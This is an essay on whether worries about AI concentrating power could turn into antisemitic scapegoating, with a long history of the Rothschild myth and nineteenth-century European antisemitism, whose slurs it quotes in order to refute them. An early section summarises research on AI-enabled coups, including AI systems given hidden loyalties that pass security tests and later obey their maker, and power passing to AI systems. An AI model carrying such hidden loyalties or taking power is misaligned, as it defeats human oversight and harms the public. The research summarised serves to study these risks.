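# Could concerns about AI concentrating power be captured by scapegoating narratives?

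## The worry about AI and power, and what capture means

Many people worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will let a few companies, governments or individuals control everyone else. They include AI researchers, campaigners against large technology companies and some of those companies' executives. Railroads, banks and mobile phone networks prompted similar fears. In several of those cases, the public directed some of its anger at people who had little or nothing to do with the harm, most often Jews and, in the American West, Chinese workers. Whether anger about AI could be misdirected in the same way depends partly on how well founded the original worry is, because baseless fears and sound ones go wrong in different ways.

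### Why AI might concentrate power

Rulers need other people's cooperation. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to process the orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. The strongest case against AI is that it could let a ruler go ahead even if they do.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could be used to seize power. The leaders of a state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then install, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later obey their maker. Or a handful of insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any human at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and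 his co-authors think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, because it would need no mass movement or faction in the army.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to their cruelty. His main fear about automated weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". The essay extends the point to the economy. It argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that if people lose that leverage, a small group with enormous wealth could in effect set government policy.

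*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of power that, unlike a coup, nobody has to plan. Governments and markets serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without them. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need staff and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending comes to about 70% of GDP and payment for labor to about 60%. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose to firms that did not, and wages would stop being the main way money reaches people. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to respond to what its citizens want, and the companies paying those taxes could spend some of their profits on influencing the state. The paper adds that much of the power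 could pass to the AI systems themselves, so the winners need not be a human elite.

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives that depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as a shared assumption. Progress has been fast enough so far to make that assumption reasonable. The claim that more capable AI will weaken citizens is still mostly a prediction.

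In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, describes AI's concentration of power as a problem that already exists. It considers the usefulness of a chatbot less important than whether the unaccountable power of the company behind it is good for society. Many people encounter AI when an employer or a public agency uses it on them.

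Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are approximate because they convert different chips to a common unit and miss some owners. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the best-known models, mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's supply, and the five best-equipped developers together were probably using less than half. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

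Revenue and wealth are also uneven. According to October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Amodei compares today's personal fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of US GDP, or $600 billion today. Elon Musk had already passed that, at roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived.

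Large shares do not yet amount to control, because five owners who want the same customers check one another to some degree, and courts, tax authorities and voters check all five. Amodei worries that one of these checks is already weakening. AI data centers account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to the companies'. He sees the effect in the companies' hesitation to criticize the government and the government's opposition to regulating AI.

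Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as being "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called for a regulator, like the one for American aviation, with the power to block the release of unsafe models. He also recalled the East India Company, a trading firm that took on many of the functions of a state, and concluded that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of AI. In November, a news report said that some people at Anthropic thought very advanced AI might one day take over some decisions from humans. Amodei responded that AI must stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

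These statements carry some weight because they invite scrutiny of the speaker's own company, but they also deserve some suspicion. Amodei's list of dangerous actors puts AI companies fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. It is also not clear that an AI company is harmed when people believe its product could overturn the world order.

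One serious objection to this whole picture is that AI may turn out to be an ordinary competitive business. Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the structure of the market "is not settled" and sorts its possible futures by whether one company's model can easily replace another's and how much capital a newcomer needs. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, the market resembles generic medicine, with many suppliers and no chokepoint. If they are interchangeable but expensive, it resembles crude oil, where very large companies dominate. If they are distinct but cheap, there would be many specialists, each ahead in a niche. The largest technology companies would control the market in the way critics fear only if models are both distinct and expensive.

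Falling prices would not necessarily help the small firms, though. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a crash like those that followed the railroad booms could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Cheap AI would also do little to reduce the risk of coups, because a government that can buy loyal machines from ten competing suppliers still needs fewer soldiers. So the doubt mainly weakens the prediction of private monopoly and leaves the argument about dispensable soldiers and officials largely unaffected.

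### Terms

*Power concentration* means that a few people or organizations gain a degree of control over others that existing checks cannot limit. By this definition, a large market share is evidence of power concentration only if customers, competitors, courts and voters can no longer do much about it.

*Structural criticism* is criticism of rules, ownership and conduct that would still apply no matter who held the positions. Most of the arguments above are structural. For example, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would not change if every executive at the five largest owners of computing power resigned.

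A *scapegoating narrative* blames a group for a harm because of who its members are, regardless of what they did. A *cabal myth* is a scapegoating narrative in which the blamed group supposedly directs events in secret. *Economic antisemitism* is hostility to Jews based on claims about their wealth, trades or control of finance. Most cabal myths about economic power come from it, including the kind that nineteenth-century socialists dismissed as "the socialism of fools".

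*Capture* is the redirection of a well-founded grievance toward a scapegoat. (Political scientists use the same word for a regulator that comes to serve the industry it regulates, which is a different thing.) It comes in three degrees:

- Outsiders borrow the grievance. An antisemitic group turns up at a rally against a data center with its own leaflets.
- The movement adopts the scapegoat. The organizers put the leaflet's claims into their speeches and their platform.
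- Law or violence strikes the scapegoat. A legislature passes measures against the blamed group, or a mob attacks its members.

The degrees are a working definition for comparing episodes from different centuries, and someone else might reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. They distinguish things that people often confuse. For example, a leaflet at a rally is evidence about whoever printed it, but very little evidence about the several hundred people who came because of their electricity bills. The degrees also don't have to occur in order. One man with a gun can reach the third while the movement whose complaint he adopted is still expelling his friends from its meetings.

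### Telling criticism from scapegoating

Three questions distinguish legitimate concern from scapegoating in most cases: whether the speaker accuses people because of what they did or who they are, whether evidence could refute the charge, and whether the proposed remedy would change rules or remove people.

Two invented speakers object to the same data center. The first says, "The county gave the owner a tax exemption in a closed meeting and let the utility charge us for the new power line. The county should publish the contract and make big users pay for their own connections." The second says, "It's no accident who is behind that place. The people who always ran the banks are coming for our power and water now, and this county won't be free until they're gone."

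In the first remark, the speaker accuses the county, the utility and the owner of specific acts. If minutes, contracts or billing records showed that the meeting was open or that the owner paid for the line, the speaker would have to withdraw that accusation. The remedy is to publish a document and change the tariff, and both would bind the next owner too.

In the second remark, the speaker mentions no act that anyone could look up and identifies the culprits by a supposed lineage. The speaker names no group, but listeners who know the old stories about Jews and banking can infer which one is meant. Believers can explain away any evidence against the claim. If the records show that the owner is a listed company whose biggest shareholders are pension funds, they can answer that the funds are a front. The speaker's remedy is that certain people should go, but the speaker does not say what would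 then happen to the tax exemption.

A structural criticism can be wrong without scapegoating anyone. Amodei complains that much of the backlash against AI is unfocused and concerns things that are not really problems, such as the water that data centers use. If he is right about the water, people who overestimate a data center's consumption have made a factual mistake that measurement can correct.

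Naming individuals is not scapegoating either. The claims that Musk is too rich and that Amodei's company is too powerful are about what a person owns or does. Removing people can also be proper. Prosecuting an official for taking a bribe, for example, applies a rule to conduct. The third question identifies demands to remove people because of what they are. AI populism, the writer Jasmine Sun's 2026 term for seeing AI as an elite political project to be resisted, may or may not be scapegoating, depending on what the speaker means by "elite".

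Claims about secret plots are the hardest to distinguish from scapegoating, because cabal myths are also stories about secret control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a few people might conspire to seize a state, which a quick reader could mistake for such a myth. But they describe an opportunity open to anyone in certain positions, whatever their origin. They propose audits that might or might not find hidden loyalties in AI systems, and rules that would bind whoever runs the project. A test for scapegoating shouldn't condemn every allegation of a plot, because small groups do sometimes plot and such a test would protect them.

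### Why some groups attract the blame

The questions help identify a scapegoating narrative once it exists, but they do not explain why it blames one group rather than another. EBSCO's *Prejudice Theory* summarizes an account that social psychologists developed in the 1940s, in which people in social or economic difficulty turn their frustration on others who are not responsible for it, often an already marginalized group. This account explains the anger better than it explains the choice of target. If people only wanted a safe outlet, they would blame the weakest group within reach, yet stories about economic ruin have often blamed bankers.

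*Sacrificial lambs dressed in wolves' clothing* (Glick, 2002) sets out the psychologist Peter Glick's ideological model of scapegoating. The model starts from a shared misfortune whose real causes are complicated, such as inflation or a lost war. People want an explanation, preferably one that also tells them what to do, and a movement that offers one gains followers if its story fits what they already believe. People are unlikely to believe that a poor and powerless minority crashed the currency, so the culprit has to be a group they already consider both able and willing to harm them. Minorities whose success others envy and whose loyalty they doubt fit that description. To people who accept the story, attacking the group feels like self-defense.

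This is why scapegoaters overstate their victims' abilities. *The Psychology of Anti-Semitism*, a newspaper essay by one of Glick's collaborators, quotes the claim that "scapegoat ideologies must necessarily exaggerate the perceived competence of the scapegoated group". The essay applies this idea to the Tutsi in Rwanda and to professionals and intellectuals in 1970s Cambodia, people whom their neighbors had tolerated or even befriended in secure times.

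The model predicts that belief in a powerful, cunning and dangerous Jewry should spread during crises and lead to more discrimination. Bilewicz and Krzeminski (2010), in *Anti-Semitism in Poland and Ukraine*, tested this in two countries where the end of communism had brought high inflation and a loss of control over everyday life. Dolan (2026), in *New psychological model explains why antisemitism emerges*, reported a more recent study in which the belief that Jews have too much power contributed to antisemitism at both ends of the political spectrum. If that is right, a movement can be vulnerable to antisemitism whether it is on the left or the right.

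The weak point in Glick's account of scapegoating is its reliance on crisis. Mols and Jetten present evidence that prejudice and hostility between groups can be just as common in prosperous times as in hard ones. This weakens Glick's account of when scapegoating happens more than his account of whom it targets, but timing matters for AI. An AI boom could make a country richer overall while many of its people lose standing, so someone who waited for a recession before worrying about scapegoating might wait too long. Some hostility also starts without a myth. Realistic conflict theory, which *From Realistic Conflict to Relative Deprivation* discusses, traces it to groups competing for the same scarce jobs or trade.

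The social theorist Moishe Postone argued that scapegoating could not explain the Nazis' murder of Jews. Late in the war, while the Red Army was crushing German forces, the regime diverted vehicles from supplying its troops to carrying Jews to the gas chambers. A government that only wanted someone to blame would have kept using those vehicles to supply its troops.

Postone (1980), in *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism*, looked for the explanation in how capitalism appears to people who live under it. Following Marx, he held that everything made for sale has two sides. A loaf of bread is a concrete thing to eat and also a quantity of value, which shows up as a price. Both sides belong to the same system, but people can see the bread, the oven and the baker, and can't see the forces that set the price and may close the bakery. They can come to see the visible side as natural and honest,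 and only the invisible side, money and finance, as capitalism. *Critical Theory and the Critique of Antisemitism* calls the result a "fetishized anti-capitalism", meaning a revolt that mistakes one appearance of the system for the whole of it.

In the last step of Postone's argument, people identify the invisible side of capitalism with a particular group. European tradition had long associated Jews with money and with having no country of their own. The power that antisemites ascribed to them was intangible, mobile and international, much like the power of capital. So Jews came to seem the embodiment of capital, and attacking them could feel like rebelling against capitalism even though it left the factories and their owners in place. If Postone is right, AI could easily lead people to the same mistake, because residents can see a data center's fence and hear its fans but can't see the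 decisions behind it, which happen in bond markets, boardrooms and software.

Some critics on the left object to how people use Postone's theory. Weekly Worker, a British communist newspaper, complains that activists in Germany have turned the contrast between concrete and abstract into a "cudgel against the left". It cites a panelist in a Hamburg radio debate for whom criticism of bankers always comes down to "the wicked Jew". Postone could still be right about the 1930s, but he describes how anger at finance can become antisemitic without giving a way to tell when it has. Anyone who treats the possibility as proof will see antisemitism in every demand for bank regulation. But a campaigner who wants banks to hold more capital against their loans is objecting to a practice, making a claim that the banks' accounts could disprove, and asking for a rule that would apply to any banker.

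## Railways, crashes and the Rothschild myth in Europe, 1840s to 1914

Under a law of June 1842, the French state paid for the trackbed and bridges of the country's first main railways, and companies backed by private financiers laid the rails and ran the trains. The republican newspaper *Le National* opposed handing the lines to private companies at all, and it accused the company behind the northern railway of corrupting parliament, but neither complaint depended on who the bankers were.

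The Nord railway ran from Paris to Lille and the Belgian border. In September 1845 the government awarded it to a group led by James de Rothschild, head of the Paris branch of a banking family that lent to governments across Europe. The contract also named two banking houses that were not Jewish, Hottinguer and the partnership of Charles Laffitte and Edward Blount. Jewish bankers did not act as a bloc either. The Jewish Virtual Library describes a rivalry over French railways among the Rothschilds, the Foulds and the Pereire brothers, all families of Jewish origin. It adds that the Nord severely strained the Rothschilds' finances, though according to the Rothschild Archive the railway became very profitable.

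### From railway contracts to "the kings of the age"

Alphonse Toussenel, a journalist and follower of the utopian socialist Charles Fourier, turned the complaint about railways into a book against Jews, *Les Juifs, rois de l'époque* ("The Jews, Kings of the Age"), published in 1845. He expected the Nord contract to go to Rothschild, "a Jew made a baron by a very Christian king", or failing that to some Englishman.

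Much of Toussenel's argument would have worked without mentioning Jews. Oliver Schulz describes it in a chapter of König and Schulz's *Antisemitismus im 19. Jahrhundert aus internationaler Perspektive* (2019). Toussenel held that a "financial feudalism" had replaced the old nobility. He argued that a few houses had cornered trade, credit, the press and the best financial posts, and that each post came with privileges, as a feudal estate once had. He also accused liberals of a double standard, because they had banned the lottery as immoral yet let a banker play the stock exchange with loaded dice, make millions on news he had invented and ruin a hundred families. A law against market manipulation could have addressed that complaint.

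Toussenel ended the passage on the lottery in *Les Juifs, rois de l'époque* with "everything for the Jews, everything by the Jews". He used "Jew" for anybody who lived by trade or lending, and according to the preface to the second edition, in 1847, he treated Jew, usurer and trafficker as synonyms. The book was also hostile to Protestant countries, above all Britain. The title page of the 1847 edition placed a remark by the minister of public works, that legitimate speculation means buying cheap and selling dear, above the story of Jesus driving the merchants from the Temple.

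Even if Toussenel meant "Jew" as the name of an occupation, the word already named a people. It therefore disgraced Jewish tailors who had never been to the stock exchange, and unlike a Catholic stockbroker, they could not escape the label by changing jobs. The second edition also called Jews "a horde of usurers and lepers", which is hard to read as a remark about an occupation. Fourier had already drawn the practical conclusion that governments should force Jews into productive work and admit only one merchant family for every hundred in farming and manufacturing. His proposal resembles the mistake Postone later described, because it treats farms and workshops as honest and money as the only evil.

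Some of Toussenel's allies objected. The Fourierist publishing house had doubts about the title and released the first edition only with an added explanation. When the second edition appeared, Victor Considerant, the movement's leader, let its newspaper print a scathing review under his name. Toussenel replied that his old friends were too fond of Jews and too kind to capital. The movement was arguing about whether to adopt this scapegoating narrative, and its leaders were mostly against it.

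Other socialists were less careful. In 1846 Pierre Leroux reused Toussenel's title for an article. He insisted that he meant a "Jewish spirit" of greed and not the Jewish people, and cited a dictionary that defined "Jew" as a moneylender. He also called the Bank of England the real government of Britain, an early version of the idea that financiers rule in secret. *Socialist Anti-Semitism, Defense of a Bourgeois Jew* (Green, 1985) lists similar hostility in other founders of French socialism. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon called the Jew "by temperament an anti-producer", and the revolutionary Auguste Blanqui filled letters with remarks about Jewish usury. In 1873 a leading French dictionary still gave "a person who practices usury" as a colloquial meaning of *juif*.

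### The Fampoux derailment and the Waterloo story

On July 8, 1846, less than three weeks after the Nord opened to the public, a long train pulled by two locomotives derailed near the village of Fampoux. Thirteen cars went down the embankment, several of them into a flooded peat bog. By the official count, 14 people died, and about 40 were injured. Rumors put the death toll as high as 200, but soldiers who searched the bog for more bodies found none.

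The company suggested that the state-built embankment had sunk. Official investigators rejected this and looked at the train's speed. A ministerial order limited trains with two locomotives to 24 kilometers an hour, and witnesses put this one at 35 to 40. A first court acquitted all four accused employees because nobody could establish the cause of the derailment. In December an appeal court convicted the engineer in charge of operations and the driver of the leading locomotive of involuntary manslaughter, and sent each to prison for fifteen days. The judges added that officials had watched the company ignore the speed limit every day. The evidence therefore supported a serious complaint that the company ran its trains too fast and the state did not enforce its own rule.

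In the summer of 1846, Georges Mathieu-Dairnvaell, a left-wing pamphleteer who signed himself "Satan", published the 36-page *Edifying and Curious History of Rothschild I, King of the Jews*. It sold tens of thousands of copies across Europe. The pamphlet attacked railway speculation and made use of the accident, but its most lasting passage was about the Battle of Waterloo, fought 31 years earlier.

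In Dairnvaell's story, James's brother Nathan Rothschild watched Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in June 1815 and galloped to the coast. A storm was keeping every ship in port, so he paid a fisherman a fortune to take him to England. He reached London a day before the official news and made 20 million francs on the stock exchange. Nathan had died in 1836 and could not reply. The pamphlet called the family "our evil genius," and for French readers in 1846 its story linked the deaths at Fampoux to those at Waterloo by presenting the same family as having profited from both.

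Brian Cathcart, a journalist and historian of how the news of Waterloo reached London, traced the story to this pamphlet and compared it with records from 1815. His *Nathan Rothschild and the Battle of Waterloo* concludes that Nathan was not at the battle. Nothing in Nathan's surviving business letters suggests that he arranged special couriers for news of it. The first person known to have brought the news to London was a "Mr C of Dover", who had heard it in Ghent. He was telling anyone in the City who would listen on the morning of June 21, and at least three newspapers printed his account that day.

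Nathan did get early news. That Wednesday, an Edinburgh newspaper's London correspondent reported that Nathan had received a letter from Ghent and was at the Foreign Office. Some weeks later, a bank employee wrote to Nathan that he had "done well" by his early information about the victory. So he probably bought government securities on Wednesday afternoon and sold them at a profit after the official dispatch arrived that night.

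Prices limit how much Rothschild can have made, and they rule out the later claim that he first spread rumors of a defeat to buy cheaply. Omnium, the government security that followed the war news most closely, opened on Wednesday at 4¾% above its issue price, rose to about 6% and closed at 4¾% again. Before that morning it had never been above 4¾%, so the fall back to that level was not a panic. On Thursday it reached 8% or more. Someone who bought at 5% would have made a good profit overnight, but the contractors who had taken up that month's government loan at the issue price, in far larger amounts, did much better.

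The legend persisted, changing as its details were corrected. Once people accepted that Nathan had been in London, later versions claimed that relays of horsemen or carrier pigeons had brought him the news. Cathcart's *The Rothschild Libel* (2015) shows that some of the supporting evidence was manufactured. Historians long quoted a London newspaper of June 20, 1815, as reporting that Rothschild had "made great purchases of stock". Surviving copies of that issue contain no such line, and the quotation seems to come from a Scottish historian writing in 1848. An American visitor's diary that mentioned Rothschild's couriers turned out in 1957 to be a late nineteenth-century forgery.

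Many people who repeated the tale had nothing against Jews. It appeared in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and Allen Dulles, the former CIA head, used it in a book on spying to illustrate the value of early information. In 1940 the Nazi government made it into a propaganda film. People are more likely to believe a story from a propagandist if they have already read it in an encyclopedia.

Dairnvaell's opponents answered quickly, and the Rothschild Archive holds two of the replies. *Réponse de Rothschild Ier, roi des Juifs à Satan Dernier*, an illustrated satire, defends the family and gives its own account of the derailment. *Nouvelle réponse du prince des Israélites*, a shorter reply from the same year, defends James's charity and business dealings. Writing in an English radical newspaper that September, Friedrich Engels was delighted that Dairnvaell, an unknown man who owned only the clothes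 he wore, had forced "King Rothschild" to defend himself twice. Engels treated Dairnvaell's pamphlet as a clever new way to attack financiers and seems not to have minded what else it attacked.

Violence followed in the revolution of February 1848. Near Paris, a crowd looted and burned a Rothschild villa at Suresnes. But people also looted property of King Louis-Philippe at neighboring Neuilly, and the historian Maurice Agulhon reads these attacks mainly as attacks on the rich. In Alsace, crowds attacked ordinary Jews. Many of their neighbors had long associated them with moneylending, although König and Schulz note that Christians did most of the moneylending in the countryside. Only the Alsatian attacks clearly reached the third degree of capture.

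### A failed Catholic bank, a bestseller and the Panama bribes

The Nord stayed in private hands until the 1930s. The pamphlets against its owners remained a minor genre after 1848 until a bank failure in 1882 gave them a much larger readership.

Eugène Bontoux, who had once managed railways for the Rothschilds in Austria, founded the Union Générale in 1878 as a bank for Catholics. Priests and royalist families put their savings into it. Its shares, issued at 500 francs, traded above 3,000 at the end of 1881, and in January 1882 the bank collapsed. Bontoux and many of his investors blamed the Rothschilds and Jewish finance. The court that tried Bontoux found that the bank had bought its own shares to support the price and had falsely reported share issues as fully subscribed. A bank that supports its share price this way fails as soon as it runs out of money to buy with. Rival bankers no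 doubt welcomed the failure, and some traders had bet on it. The investors' anger was justified, but they had most reason to be angry with Bontoux, who had told them to blame the Rothschilds.

Four years later the journalist Édouard Drumont published *La France juive* ("Jewish France"), 1,200 pages in two volumes. It went through 140 printings in two years. According to the introduction to *Anti-Semitism and Revolution*, the Jewish writer Bernard Lazare's 1899 reply to Drumont, Drumont's book had reached 210 printings by 1941 and had readers in all classes. Some buyers reportedly wanted to see which of their acquaintances Drumont had named. The book mixed religious, racial and economic hatred, and blamed the Rothschilds for the crash of 1882. Busi's *Gougenot des Mousseaux and Development of Antisemitism in France* also treats the struggle over banking as one source of antisemitism's appeal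 in the period.

Drumont took a good deal from Toussenel, whose own book had a third edition in the same year. In one passage that Schulz quotes, Drumont complains that capitalist power, "concentrated in a small number of hands", governs the economic life of whole peoples and makes workers its servants. A critic of any large industry might write the same, but Drumont began the thought with the words "thanks to the Jew". Elsewhere he claimed that Jews had conquered France as 60,000 Normans once conquered the Saxons. A claim like that could not be confirmed or refuted from a bank's accounts, and no banking law could satisfy someone who believed it.

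The Panama scandal suited Drumont better than an invented one would have, because much of it was true. Ferdinand de Lesseps, the builder of the Suez Canal, had raised money from hundreds of thousands of small French investors to dig a canal through Panama. By the late 1880s the company was nearly bankrupt. It needed parliament's permission to sell lottery bonds, and it bribed politicians and newspapers to get it. Parliament agreed in 1888, but the bonds sold badly and the company went into liquidation in 1889. The investors lost most of their savings.

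In 1892 Drumont's new newspaper, *La Libre Parole*, helped expose the affair by publishing accusations about the bribes. Charles Baïhaut, a former minister of public works, confessed to taking money and went to prison. Three of the men who had handed out or arranged payments, Jacques de Reinach, Cornelius Herz and Émile Arton, came from Jewish families, and Drumont presented the affair as a Jewish plot against French savers. This account left out most of the people responsible. De Lesseps and his son, who ran the company and concealed its losses, were not Jewish, and neither was Baïhaut. Reinach and Herz were go-betweens, and an honest newspaper would have named them along with everyone else. The useful remedy was to require companies by law to publish honest accounts and ministers to disclose their interests.

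Drumont was right about the bribery, which helps explain how capture works. Readers who had seen respectable newspapers take the company's money had some reason to trust the editor who had exposed it. He could then use that trust to persuade them of a story the evidence did not support.

Antisemitism also entered arguments about market rules. *L'antisémitisme et la réforme de la Bourse de Paris* examines how modern antisemitism fed French politicians' debate between 1893 and 1898 over how to organize the Paris stock exchange. The exchange's official brokers held a legal monopoly but faced an unofficial market where many Jewish and foreign dealers worked. The rules adopted in 1898 strengthened that monopoly. A rule about who may trade can have a good purpose, such as making someone answerable for unpaid debts, but in this case hostility to Jewish dealers also served the interests of their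 competitors.

### Germany and Austria after the crash of 1873

German readers knew of Toussenel's book by 1845, when a newspaper reviewed it rather mockingly. In 1851 an editor in Erfurt published parts of it in translation to warn Prussians what parliamentary government had done to France. König and Schulz's volume suggests that the people who described capitalism as Jewish in Germany were mainly conservatives and Christian nationalists rather than socialists.

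They found a large audience after 1873. German unification and French war reparations had set off a boom, and an 1870 law let promoters form joint-stock companies without state approval. Promoters formed hundreds, many of them worthless. The Vienna stock exchange crashed in May 1873, and Berlin's followed that autumn.

Some of the misconduct had already come out. In February 1873 Eduard Lasker, a Jewish liberal member of the Prussian parliament, described how well-connected men had improperly obtained railway concessions and profited from them. The men he accused included the promoter Bethel Strousberg, who was born Jewish and had converted to Christianity, and the senior official Hermann Wagener, a conservative who had long opposed political rights for Jews. Lasker accused both of specific acts, and Wagener had to leave office.

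In December 1874 the journalist Otto Glagau, who had lost money in the crash, began a series in *Die Gartenlaube*, a hugely popular family magazine. He described real frauds in detail, but also claimed, without a proper count, that 90% of the promoters and speculators were Jews. Jews made up a large share of Berlin's bankers, partly because laws and guilds had kept their grandparents out of most other trades, but Prussian noblemen had lent their names to many of the bad companies and sat on their boards. Glagau later reduced his argument to the slogan that the social question was the Jewish question.

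Around 1880 Glagau and others formed the Berlin movement, a loose collection of groups hostile to Jews, liberals and socialists. Its best-known speaker was Adolf Stoecker, a preacher at the imperial court. He had founded a Christian party in 1878 to win workers away from the Social Democrats, but it got fewer than 1,500 votes in Berlin that year. He then began attacking Jews in his speeches, and small traders and craftsmen came to hear him.

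In 1881, antisemites presented the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, with a petition signed by about a quarter of a million people. It complained at length about Jewish wealth and asked the government to restrict Jewish immigration, remove Jews from positions of authority, keep them from teaching in elementary schools and resume counting them separately in official statistics. None of these demands would have made it harder to sell shares in a worthless company. Bismarck ignored the petition. Other measures dealt with the frauds. Prussia began buying up its private railways in 1879, and a company law of 1884 made founders liable for what they told investors.

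These reforms did not stop the antisemites, partly because their voters had other troubles. In 1887 Otto Böckel, a folklorist, won a seat in parliament for the rural district around Marburg, in Hesse. Farmers there were in debt to lenders and cattle dealers, many of whom were Jewish, and Böckel campaigned against both Jews and great landowners. Antisemitic parties won five of parliament's 397 seats in 1890 and sixteen in 1893, when about 264,000 people, or 3.4% of voters, supported them. Sixteen was the most seats they won in this period, and by 1903 they were down to eleven. They quarreled constantly and passed no significant anti-Jewish law.

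The small antisemitic parties remained outsiders, but a party close to the state adopted their scapegoat. In December 1892 the German Conservative Party put opposition to "Jewish influence" into its program. The Agrarian League, a farmers' lobby founded two months later, did not accept Jewish members and soon had many more followers than Böckel ever did.

In Vienna, antisemites governed. Karl Lueger's Christian Social Party won the city council in 1895 with the votes of shopkeepers and craftsmen who feared department stores and factories. The emperor refused several times to confirm Lueger as mayor but gave way in 1897. Lueger then brought gas, electricity and streetcars under city ownership, a practical answer to complaints about private monopolies, but he continued to denounce Jews at election time. The public gasworks would have run just as well without this rhetoric, and Lueger showed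 that a politician can carry out a sound reform while still scapegoating a minority.

### "The socialism of fools"

Ferdinand Kronawetter, a left-liberal member of the Austrian parliament, gave Lueger's opponents a good line in April 1889, when he told a voters' association in the Margareten district of Vienna that antisemitism was nothing but "the socialism of the fool of Vienna". German Social Democrats took up the phrase, and many people still credit it to one of their leaders, August Bebel. In an interview published in 1894, Bebel said he thought it was Kronawetter's.

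The joke implies that the antisemite has noticed a real injustice but misunderstood its cause. The German Social Democratic Party set out this theory at its Cologne congress in October 1893, a few months after the antisemites had won their sixteen seats.

Bebel gave the main speech. He explained that Jews were numerous in commerce because Christian rulers had for centuries barred them from farming and the guilds. He then described the groups that voted for antisemites. Craftsmen competed with factories and met Jewish merchants who sold the factories' goods. Farmers borrowed from Jewish dealers because nobody else would lend to them. Students and civil servants wanted fewer rivals for posts. In his account, each group blamed the Jews it dealt or competed with for hardship that the economy caused.

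In the resolution that followed, the Social Democrats argued that small producers were losing out to large-scale capitalism and that no measure against Jews could save them. They predicted that these producers would sooner or later discover that their enemy was the whole capitalist class, Christian or Jewish, and that only socialism could free them. In the party's view, the antisemites were therefore working for the revolution against their will, by stirring up people whom the Social Democrats would eventually win over. The party would fight antisemitism, but it expected economic development to do much to defeat it.

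Lazare thought something similar might happen in France. In *Antisemitism, Its History and Causes* (1894), he suggested that Jewish and Christian capitalists might forget their differences and unite against the workers, and that antisemitism would then lose its economic grounds.

French socialists soon had to decide what the theory meant in practice. In December 1894 a military court convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army captain, of selling secrets to Germany. By early 1898 it was becoming clear that another officer was guilty and that the army was protecting him. Crowds attacked Jews and looted their shops in dozens of French towns. The violence was worse in Algiers, whose voters elected Drumont to parliament that May.

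Jules Guesde, who led the most strictly Marxist of the French parties, disliked antisemitism but thought workers should stay out of the Dreyfus affair. He saw Dreyfus as a rich officer caught up in a quarrel between two parts of the ruling class. Workers had suffered wrongs of their own, he argued, and campaigning alongside liberal politicians would make them forget who their enemies were.

Jean Jaurès came to the opposite view slowly. In 1894 he complained in parliament that the army treated Dreyfus more gently than ordinary soldiers. The next year, after visiting Algeria, he wrote that a genuine revolutionary spirit was spreading there under the "somewhat narrow" form of antisemitism. This was Kronawetter's theory, except that Jaurès did not call the antisemites fools. By the summer of 1898 he had examined the evidence, and in *Les Preuves* ("The Proofs") he exposed the forged documents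 in the case. He argued that misfortune had stripped Dreyfus of his class, leaving a human being whom the state had wronged, and that socialists could defend the parts of the law that protected everyone without defending capitalism. Jaurès eventually won the argument, and open antisemitism became much harder to sustain on the French left after the affair.

In 1898 a group of Jewish workers in Paris published a letter to the French Socialist Party criticizing its hesitation. As late as 1897 a committee of Blanqui's followers had declared itself equally opposed to antisemitism and "to the Jews". But Green also cites a middle-class Jewish newspaper that repeatedly had to acknowledge that only the socialists were defending Jews while parliament kept silent.

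### Did the antisemites' voters become socialists?

At first glance, the German election results support the Cologne resolution. The antisemitic parties stalled after 1893, while the Social Democrats grew their share of the vote from 23% that year to almost 35% in 1912, when they became the largest party in parliament. In Saxony, where the antisemites had held six seats in 1893, the Social Democrats took 22 of the kingdom's 23 seats in 1903.

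But party totals do not show who changed sides. The electorate was growing, and cities were growing faster, so a Social Democratic gain in Saxony could have come from young factory workers who had never voted for another party. The gains there did not last either, and in 1907 the party kept only eight of its Saxon seats. The resolution was about small farmers, shopkeepers and craftsmen, and many of those who left the antisemitic parties had an alternative that suited them better than the Social Democrats. A farmer in Hesse who had lost faith in Böckel could join the Agrarian League without coming to blame the capitalist class, because the League offered him tariffs and cheap supplies along with the same view of Jews.

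Vienna offers more support for the prediction. In the parliamentary election of 1911, a year after Lueger's death, the Social Democrats overtook the Christian Socials in the city. Food prices had risen, and Lueger's successors were quarreling among themselves. Some former Christian Social voters probably switched parties. It is less clear that they had changed their minds about Jews, since people can change their vote over food prices and still be prejudiced.

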